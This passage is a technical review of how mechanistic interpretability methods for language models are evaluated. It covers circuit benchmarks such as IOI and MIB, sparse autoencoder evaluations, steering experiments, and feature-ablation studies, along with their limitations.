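ACC++ can show that a Name Mover Head would not have attended to "Mary" without a certain signal, but not that the model's answer would have changed, since other heads might have compensated. To test that, Franco and colleagues changed the signals in the running model. This affected performance on IOI more than changing random signals did, even though it barely altered the residual stream (the cosine similarity before and after was close to 0.99). Like researchers who build attribution graphs, they intervened on the model to confirm that what they had found matters for its behaviour.

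### Problems with the answer key

Comparisons of this kind are still common. *S^3martCirc* (September 2026) scored a new method by the percentage of the IOI circuit it recovered. The method outperformed most others tested, and only activation patching did comparably well. Patching has an advantage in such a test because the reference circuit was itself found by patching. A method whose results differ from that circuit could be wrong, or it could have found something that patching missed.

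Some reference circuits are known to contain mistakes. The original Docstring circuit included two first-layer heads that Conmy and colleagues later judged irrelevant to the task. O'Neill and Bui's method left both out, which lowered its score. Heads missing from the reference circuit can also lower a method's score. If a circuit really has 30 heads and the reference lists 26 of them, a method that finds all 30 and no others will have a precision of 87%.

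The IOI key also gives a single circuit for all prompts, which may be too simple. Franco and colleagues found that the graphs for GPT-2 Small fall into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. The same Name Mover Head appears in both groups but responds to different signals. When the right answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer is the first name, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Scoring a method against a list of heads does not measure whether it finds this difference.

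A method can also pass tests of faithfulness without recovering the known heads. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small. It counted how many of 15 well-established IOI heads appeared among each method's top 15 components, and separately measured how much of the behaviour each circuit preserved. One method, CD-T, needs no contrast prompts or gradients. It splits every activation into a part relevant to the prediction and a part that isn't, and carries both forward through the network.

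| Method | Known heads recovered | Behaviour preserved: patching test | Behaviour preserved: zero-ablation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 9 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Attribution patching, adaptive-path variant | 10 of 15 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

CD-T recovered none of the known heads, yet its circuit did best on the ablation test. The variant that recovered the most heads did poorly on that test. Seth and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be faithful even if it differs from the one in the literature, and that researchers should report both ablation results and recovery of known heads.

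Seth and colleagues' results don't quite show two equally good circuits. The faithfulness tests kept about 70% of the model's components, so CD-T's circuit could have contained many of the known heads further down its ranking. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLP layers, which the list of 15 heads excludes by design. ACDC's low scores are also partly due to the test, which fixed the circuit size that ACDC normally chooses itself. Still, the table makes it hard to use overlap with a known circuit to measure whether a method has found a circuit that works.

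One way to avoid these problems is to build a network whose circuit is known in advance. O'Neill and Bui did this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, and got an AUC of 1.0 on four programs. But such a network does only one thing, so no ordinary prompt turns its circuit off. They therefore made negative examples by zeroing the activations of the circuit's parts and adding noise to the others. They acknowledge that a good score was to be expected.

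Researchers also have few known circuits to compare against. Bayat Makou and colleagues list ten behaviours that researchers have worked out by hand, among them copying repeated text, completing three-letter acronyms, subject-verb agreement and arithmetic. Most comparisons use only two or three of these, on small models, and developers can adjust their methods until the methods do well on those few. The behaviours also suit patching, because each has a short template and an answer that is easy to score.

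An intervention-free method is most useful where no such template exists, but these comparisons can't check it there. Ferrando and Voita then applied theirs to 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2-7B. They found that some of the most important heads in the lower layers join the pieces of a split word, and that the heads most active on computer code differ from those most active on addition. These findings are plausible, but there was no patching circuit for ordinary text to compare them with.

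## Benchmarks that score methods and dictionaries by intervention

A researcher can score a circuit without an answer key by measuring its faithfulness. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark built on this test. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that split activations into features. The circuit track directly compares patching with Ferrando and Voita's information flow routes, a method that only reads activations and ranks components by how much they contribute to the residual stream.

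### How MIB scores a circuit

The circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Some models can't do some of the tasks (GPT-2 Small gets 3% of the science questions right), and the benchmark covers eleven combinations of model and task. Every prompt comes with fixed contrast prompts. For IOI, the contrast prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name.

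A method has to rank all the connections between the model's components. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, sets everything else to its value on the contrast prompt, and measures m, usually the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. It repeats this for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 50% of the connections. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

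where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If m is 3.0 in the full model, −1.0 with everything ablated and 2.0 with a tenth of the connections intact, that circuit has a faithfulness of 3/4.

MIB then plots faithfulness against k, the proportion of connections kept, and calculates two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

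The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that hurt performance. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's, in either direction, so 0 is the best score. CMD better measures whether an explanation covers the whole mechanism, including parts such as the Negative Name Mover Heads.

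Half of each area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the connections, and only a tenth comes from circuits with 10% or fewer, so circuits small enough for a person to study have little influence on the score. If a method's circuits achieve nothing until they contain half the network and then improve linearly, their CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, about what random rankings get.

### Information flow routes against patching

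The table gives CMD scores on the public test set (lower is better). Attribution patching uses a single gradient for each prompt, while the integrated-gradients version averages gradients at several points between the prompt and its contrast. Activation patching was too slow to run on most of the models.

| Task and model | Random | Information flow routes | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Activation patching |
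|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.06 | – |
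| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.11 | – |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |

Information flow routes did worse than attribution patching in every row, usually by a wide margin. They beat random rankings in eight of the eleven rows, three times by less than 0.1. On the private test set, the two IOI results that were worse than random stayed worse than random, but the result for the harder ARC questions is unstable, since the method scored 0.53 there. The method is clearly better than chance at IOI only on GPT-2 Small, the model used in the earlier comparisons with the patching circuit. Those comparisons therefore gave too favourable an impression of how it would do on larger models.

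The CPR results are similar. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, information flow routes scored 0.58, attribution patching 1.20, its integrated-gradients version 1.85, and activation patching 2.30.

The contrast prompts may explain some of this gap. MIB ablates with values from a contrast prompt, and attribution patching uses the same prompts to rank connections, while information flow routes rank them without those prompts. Ferrando and Voita themselves needed contrast prompts to filter out heads that are active on almost any text. But the prompts can't explain the whole gap. When Mueller and colleagues ran attribution patching with average activations in place of contrast values, its CMD rose to between 0.04 and 0.29, which was still better than information flow routes in all eleven rows.

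Information flow routes did better when the score didn't depend on ablation. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to implement a known, simplified IOI circuit, which let them score each ranking by its ROC AUC against the true connections. Information flow routes got 0.71, the same as the integrated-gradients version of attribution patching and just below standard attribution patching at 0.73. Activation patching got 0.28, well below the 0.44 of random rankings. This is only one artificial network, so it can't outweigh the other eleven results, but it suggests that the method's poor results elsewhere are partly due to how MIB scores methods.

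Exact patching does surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because each run took so long. They also point out that patching measures one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating thousands together, as the benchmark does. Attribution patching has the same limitation, yet it did much better on both Qwen-2.5 tasks without changing any activations. MIB is therefore good evidence against ranking components by how much they write to the residual stream, but not evidence that finding a circuit requires interventions.

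Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes three teams' entries in the circuit track. One team averaged several kinds of attribution patching with a method that learns which connections to prune. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, slightly above activation patching. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts, and got a CMD of 0.01 on IOI in Qwen-2.5. The third scored whole paths from input to output by intervening on them. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5. All three teams started from gradient estimates or interventions, so the competition produced no new results for methods that only read activations. The leaderboard remains open to new entries.

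### Which features carry a variable

MIB's second track tests whether a set of features stores a particular variable in a hypothesized computation, such as the carried one in addition. Adding the ones digits produces a carry in the prompt 17 + 25 but not in the contrast prompt 30 + 47. If certain features store the carried one, copying their values from the contrast run into the original run should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

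Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds features by training a set of directions to maximise this score. For the other methods, Mueller and colleagues fixed the units beforehand and trained a mask to select which ones to copy. The units were either neurons, meaning single entries of the activation vector, or features from public sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The simplest baseline copies the whole activation. These are the averages across layers for Llama-3.1 8B:

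| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer chosen, ARC (easy) | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| Position of that answer in the list | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |

DAS should score highest because it is the only method that trains its features on the score. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is more informative, since both used the same kind of mask. Across Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, SAE features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons. In their best layer, they beat neurons three times, by one percentage point each time. This result is disappointing because SAE dictionaries were supposed to provide better units than neurons.

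A low score can also mean that the hypothesis is wrong. On Gemma-2, every method scored at chance for the carry-the-one variable, which the model may not have.

A high score can mislead too. In the 2025 competition, a team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised its scores on Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries. Arad and colleagues warn that nonlinear methods are flexible enough to find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. Critics of probes have long made the same complaint. Evaluating by intervention doesn't remove the problem if the features are trained to make the intervention succeed.

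### Supervised features as a yardstick

In May 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, had already compared SAEs with supervised features, on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object ("Mary"), the subject ("John") and which name comes first. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average on all prompts:

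$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{IO=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

To approximate an activation, they add the overall average and three such features, one for each attribute. To change "Mary" to "Anna", they subtract one feature and add another. This gives an approximate upper limit on what an SAE could achieve if it found the right concepts. They put both kinds of dictionary through three tests:

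1. For sufficiency, they replace the activations in part of the IOI circuit with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much of the logit difference survives. They also remove the reconstructions, to see whether the model needs them.
2. For control, they edit one attribute by changing a few features, then check whether the model predicts the same token as it does after an ordinary activation patch from a prompt with that attribute changed.
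3. For interpretability, they look for an attribute value that matches the prompts on which a feature is active, then check whether editing the features with good matches has the expected effect.

The supervised features agreed with the ordinary patch more than 80% of the time. SAEs trained on IOI prompts reconstructed activations fairly well, but they could reliably edit only the order of the names, and could edit the indirect object to a small extent. SAEs trained on general web text did worse. They often needed changes to 32 or more features, and some of these edits replaced nearly the whole activation. These SAEs controlled the model about as well as SAEs trained on IOI prompts with dictionary directions frozen at random values.

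Yet both kinds of SAE had many features that closely matched names or positions, and these matches fitted the known roles of the heads. A researcher who only inspected the features would probably have judged the dictionaries a success.

Results improved in the ICLR version (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), which added two newer designs, gated SAEs and top-K SAEs, the latter keeping only the K strongest features. Some of these were competitive with the supervised features on control, even when an edit could change only two features. But these SAEs were also trained on IOI prompts, and the top-K SAEs kept three active features per activation, as the supervised dictionary did. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't know to choose three.

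### Occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues also identified two ways in which a dictionary can misrepresent what the model uses. The first is feature occlusion, where an SAE learns the stronger of two concepts and largely misses the weaker one. One Name Mover Head's attention depends on both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned features for individual indirect objects such as "Mary" but few for individual subjects such as "John". The vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer, and when the experimenters shortened them, the SAEs learned more features for subjects. Someone reading the original dictionary could easily have concluded that the subject's name has no effect on this head.

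Over-splitting is the opposite problem. Two features should be enough to represent whether "Mary" or "John" comes first, but the SAEs learned ten or more, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme. Suppose ten features divide the "Mary first" prompts equally. Each is active only when "Mary" comes first, so its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.1. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 1 × 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.18, and the researcher would discard all ten as uninterpretable.

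More training data might not help, because the training objective can favour splitting a cluster into many features. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many randomly chosen features achieved a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data.

### Cheaper scores for a whole dictionary

Tests like these require knowing the relevant attributes in advance, so developers usually compare dictionaries on scores that don't. The simplest are reconstruction error and sparsity, usually measured as the average number of active features per token. An SAE can reduce its error by using more features, so the two scores have to be read together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats sparsity as conciseness and measures it by the number of bits needed to write down the active features. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14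 bits, so identifying 50 active features takes up to 700 bits, and recording their strengths takes more.

A low reconstruction error shows that the dictionary has kept the information in an activation, but not which parts of that information the network uses. For example, the vanilla SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on IOI prompts reconstructed activations well enough to preserve the behaviour but still gave poor control. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same objection to a newer method, which translates an activation into English and checks the translation by rebuilding the activation from it.

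Automated-description scores, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, test the written labels of features. In the version used by *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, the score is the proportion of new passages for which a language model correctly predicts from the label whether the feature is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) objects that this score depends on the prompts and settings used to generate descriptions, and that it penalizes features whose meaning is consistent but hard to put into words. The paper proposes two scores that assess features without written descriptions. These avoid some arbitrary choices, but they still don't measure what a feature does to the output.

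### Do interpretable dictionaries steer better?

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether automated-description scores predict how well a dictionary can steer a model. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and added each one's direction to the residual stream while the model followed ordinary instructions. A language-model judge rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

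Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation is 1 if the SAE with the better descriptions also steers better in every pair, and −1 if it does so in none. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better descriptions steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Even this correlation may overstate how useful the description score is, because developers often want to choose between dictionaries of similar sparsity. Among SAEs with the same sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and slightly negative for the two densest groups. All the steering scores were also low, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, so the study mostly compares SAEs that steer badly.

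Wang, Hu and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified, which raised the average steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. They report that the correlation with interpretability disappeared after this selection, but the correlation they cite, −0.07, is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection even if interpretability is unrelated to percentage improvement.

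*SAEBench* uses eight metrics because improving one can make another worse, and it reports that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) examined six of SAEBench's evaluations and found that many can't distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random variation between training runs. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, and two others came from a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features can predict a concept. The metrics agreed more on how to rank very different SAEs (a rank correlation of 0.44) than on how to rank the four similar variants (0.08).

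Two of the least reliable scores involve ablation. In Spurious Correlation Removal, a researcher trains a probe on deliberately biased data, for example with only male doctors, then ablates the SAE features associated with the bias and measures how much less biased the probe's predictions become. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether ablating the features for one class damages the probe for that class more than the others. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as the SAE trained, so an almost untrained SAE looked better than a finished one. Chanin recommends against using either score.

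This is weaker evidence against interventions than it may appear, because both scores measure the effect of ablation on a probe, and Chanin could run them on synthetic activations without a language model. The seventh score that separated the variants does involve intervening on a language model. It tests whether changing features can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering related ones. Another score from the same evaluation, which measures only whether the intended attribute changes, was much noisier. So the reliability of an interventional score depends on its design, and good reconstruction scores are valuable mainly because they are stable.

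### Is this fair to methods that only describe?

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that any benchmark reflects a judgement about which goals matter. They judge that interpretability research should locate mechanisms and validate them causally. Information flow routes are meant to capture something broader, everything that contributes to a prediction. That includes heads that do the same job on MIB's contrast prompt, which add to the circuit's size but barely raise its score.

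Makelov and colleagues raise a similar worry that their own tests may be unfair, because the three attributes are natural to a person but a model might organise the same information differently. They also say that over-splitting might not be a failure if a yes-or-no attribute isn't part of the most compact description of the activations. Their control test partly allows for this by accepting any small set of features that produces the right edit, whatever the features mean, and by letting the set differ from prompt to prompt.

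The strength of the objection depends on what the description is for. A researcher who uses a dictionary to find Arabic text in a dataset needs features that are active on Arabic, whether or not the model relies on them, so scoring that dictionary by steering would be unfair. But a graph meant to show how a model picks "Mary" implies that the components left out hardly matter, and ablating them tests that claim.

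The type of intervention also matters. Steering can push a feature well beyond its usual strength, which may make the output incoherent even if later layers normally use that feature. Patching from a contrast prompt sets each component to a value it actually takes on some input, which is one reason Mueller and colleagues chose it. Patching is a fairer test of a description than steering, although a method that has never seen the contrast prompts must still predict which difference the benchmark will test.

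## Experiments that intervene on features chosen by their activations

Researchers can check interpretations based on activations one dictionary feature at a time. They predict a feature's effect from when it is active, then ablate or steer the feature and count how often the predicted effect appears. For example, if a feature is active on mentions of coffee, amplifying it should make the model write about coffee.

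### Structure in the data and structure the model uses

Such predictions can fail because activations contain patterns from the data whether or not the network uses them. Suppose a network receives two measurements that always rise together along a curve, but processes each one separately. A dictionary trained on its activations could learn a feature for each segment of the curve. These features would reconstruct the activations well and have clear labels, but the network would not use the relationship they describe.

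Sparsity can also favour the wrong features for information the network does use. Suppose every prompt is either French or English, and either a question or a statement, and later layers use language and sentence type separately. A dictionary with features for "French", "English", "question" and "statement" has two features active on every prompt, while a dictionary with one feature for each of the four combinations has only one. Both dictionaries fit the activations equally well, so a sparsity penalty favours the second.

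How much this matters depends on the purpose. A "French question" feature is still easy to understand, and the weights should show that later layers treat it much like "French statement". But intervening on it is a limited test. Its direction overlaps with the one for French, so steering with it would probably make the output more French even though the network has no unit for French questions. A successful intervention therefore shows that a feature's activations predict its effect, but not that the feature is one of the network's own units.

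### What activates a feature and what it does to the output

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods that detect a concept can also steer a model's output toward it. They used ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts and four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3-8B. For each topic, they strengthened the matching feature and checked whether the word appeared in the next 30 tokens.

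Linear probes recognised all ten topics with 100% accuracy on test data but steered the model poorly. Probes and SAE features needed much larger edits than the logit lens and damaged the text more at the same success rate. The logit lens and a variant with an extra trained layer succeeded about 50 to 60% of the time with little loss of coherence. Asking the model to write about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

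Bhalla and colleagues blame accidental patterns in the probes' training data and inaccurate SAE labels. One feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes responded to beans. But even a perfect probe can be a poor steering direction. Suppose coffee adds (1, 0) to the activation and tea adds (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) detects coffee without responding to tea, because its dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But adding (1, −1) to the activation adds two units of coffee and removes one of tea. Changing coffee alone requires adding (1, 0).

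The test also favors the logit lens, which pushes the model directly towards the word that counts as success. The lens could not make the model write in French, because no single token stands for the language. Edits made with SAE features were nearly at right angles to those made with the logit lens, even when both produced the right topic, so a successful intervention doesn't establish that a method has found *the* direction for a concept.

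Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, looked at labels more closely. They had a language model describe each feature from three kinds of evidence:

1. The texts on which the feature is most active, which is the usual method.
2. The tokens its direction promotes when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. This uses the weights but no intervention.
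3. The tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts.

They sampled 9,600 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 Small, and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. To test a description, they amplified its feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A language-model judge had to pick which of the three sets of text fitted the description, so random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

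For features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with descriptions from activating texts, 57% with those from the unembedding matrix and 55% with those from amplification. If the judge recognised some features and guessed on the rest, the descriptions from activating texts captured the effect of only about 24% of features. The order reversed when the descriptions were tested on what activates a unit. For the neurons, 86% of descriptions from activating texts passed, compared with 71% of those from the unembedding matrix and 74% of those from amplification. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did well on both tests.

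Using the unembedding matrix worked at least as well as amplification and didn't require altering a forward pass. This suggests that descriptions from activating texts fail to capture a feature's effect on outputs because they ignore the weights, and that fixing them doesn't always require an intervention. The method works less well in early layers, where later layers still have a lot of processing to do.

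Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the contrast between inputs and outputs into two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most under the logit lens. The input score is the proportion of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

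$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

A feature that raises one of its tokens from almost nothing to the top prediction, with probability 0.8, scores about 0.8.

They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. Few scored highly on both measures. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. A feature in layer 8 that was active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A feature in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, so a search for features active on "hair" would probably have missed it.

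Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in steered text. Part of this gain arises because the score and the measure of success use the same tokens. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates the text, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement on AxBench, but their baseline is the scores published by the benchmark's creators, which are lower than those from their own unfiltered run. Compared with that unfiltered run on Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (1.2 times as high).

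*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also reports that steering with the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour is suboptimal. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that a short list of top-ranked features omits useful near-duplicates.

### Removing features that are active

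*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, July 2026) chose features purely by when they fire and then ablated them. The paper tested Gemma-2-2B on four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: copying the word that followed an earlier pattern, labelling a list by its keywords, completing rules about invented words, and translating a word. Each task had 50,000 prompts, all of which the model answered correctly.

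They kept a feature if it was active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts and was similarly consistent across prompt templates. This left between 4 and 78 features per task from dictionaries of about 65,000. They ablated all the selected features together and compared the damage with that from 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features with similar activation frequency and strength. These are five of the twelve results:

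| Task | SAE type | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Keyword labels | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Invented rules | Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

In all twelve cases, the selected set did more damage than the average random set. This is good evidence that choosing features by their activity can find ones that matter, at least as a group. The comparison is imperfect because the selected set included every feature that met the activity rule, so the control features must all have been somewhat less consistently active.

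Predicting what an individual feature does was much harder. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature on up to 64 prompts and recorded how all the logits changed. To see whether the changes agreed, they scaled each one to length 1, giving vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₙ, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_k$$

C is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits the same way. If it pushes them one way on half the prompts and the opposite way on the rest, C is about zero or slightly negative, however large each change is. With four prompts, two of the six pairs agree and four disagree, so C is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3.

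The analysis covered 239 features, counting a feature once for each task it was selected for. Only three had one consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The effects of 74 were diffuse, and the other 159 fitted none of the categories. A feature involved in copying would be expected to lack one consistent direction, since it may have to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on the next. Averaging its effect on one fixed token could make it look useless.

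The problem also affects features chosen by intervention. Hoang and colleagues analysed features that a trained mask had selected for changing the country the model attributes to a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had a single consistent direction, although between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure.

Features tied to a single word should be easier to predict. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues removed such features wherever they were active and measured the change in the word's logit. For these tests, they chose features whose decoder direction closely matched the word's embedding, then excluded any that were active at fewer than five positions in the sample text. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing the chosen features reduced the logit significantly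 more than removing other features of similar strength.

That result is about layers, and many individual features had little effect. Removing a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of features for numbers, 38% of those for function words, and only 13% of those for content nouns, the largest group. A change of 0.1 raises or lowers a small probability by about a tenth, so most of the noun features had a fairly small influence on how likely the model was to produce the noun.

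### Why an intervention may have no effect

A null result can mean that the network doesn't use the feature, that a redundant feature compensates for the one removed, or that the researcher chose the wrong intervention or measured the wrong output.

Some of the effects that Cho and colleagues found may be small because they measured only the logit of the feature's own word. They would miss the effect of a "coffee" feature that the model uses to predict "cup". Similarly, when Arad and colleagues strongly amplified a "primary" feature, the model repeated "school", which was not in the feature's token list, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". The feature's depth also matters. In the first quarter of the layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, removing a feature changed its word's logit by an average of only 0.006 to 0.07, but disrupted the intermediate layers 4 to 16 times as much as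 removing one near the end.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows in a toy network how an intervention can be badly chosen. The network compresses 32 known concepts into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each concept to the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring the sign. By the usual standard, a concept counts as recovered if the cosine similarity is at least 0.90. Bal then presented each concept alone, ablated the matching feature and measured the change in the output.

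In the well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts passed the recovery test, but ablation had no effect for two of them (9%), even though the similarity was above 0.999. The network had stored some pairs of concepts as opposites on one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each line. If one concept is (1, 0) and its opposite is (−1, 0), a feature that reads the first coordinate gets 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the feature is never active for the second concept and ablating it changes nothing.

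Steering along the same direction with the sign reversed did change the intended concept, by 203 and 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. The zeros from ablation therefore came from testing a feature that was already off, and don't show that the direction is useless. Bal's first version of the steering test had a similar fault. It always steered in the positive direction, which gave false zeros for concepts with a negative match.

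The paper's abstract also states that up to 77% of recovered features had no effect in a degraded SAE. This is misleading because the 77% refers to 17 of the 22 closest matches, whether or not they passed the recovery test. Only 11% of concepts passed on average in that configuration, and Bal names just one of the 17 as having passed. After retraining with stricter control over numerical variation, 18 of the 22 concepts passed, and three of those 18 (17%) had inactive matches. This large change in the pass rate also suggests that the results depend heavily on the training run.

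Checking recorded activations would have caught every one of these failures, because the matched feature was never active when its concept was present. Bal's results are therefore evidence against choosing features by decoder direction alone and, if anything, support looking at when they fire. The same check on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, with 83 hand-written concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5, found seven matches, one of them inactive, which is too small a sample to estimate how often matched features are inactive.

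Redundancy is harder to detect. Suppose features A and B are each enough to produce an answer. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. If only B produces the answer, removing A still changes nothing, but removing B destroys the answer. A researcher has to remove A alone, B alone, and both together to tell these cases apart. Hoang and colleagues removed whole sets of features, so redundancy within a set couldn't hide the set's effect, but this doesn't show which features in the set matter.

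Cho and colleagues interpret some of their results as redundancy among features. After they removed a feature from LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama models, the feature's word stayed within twice its previous rank 96 to 98% of the time. For the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62 to 71%. But they measured the rank at the same layer, right after removing the feature. A stable rank there could mean that other features already supported the word, or that the removed feature had contributed little. The collections also cover different models, so the difference may not come from the SAEs.

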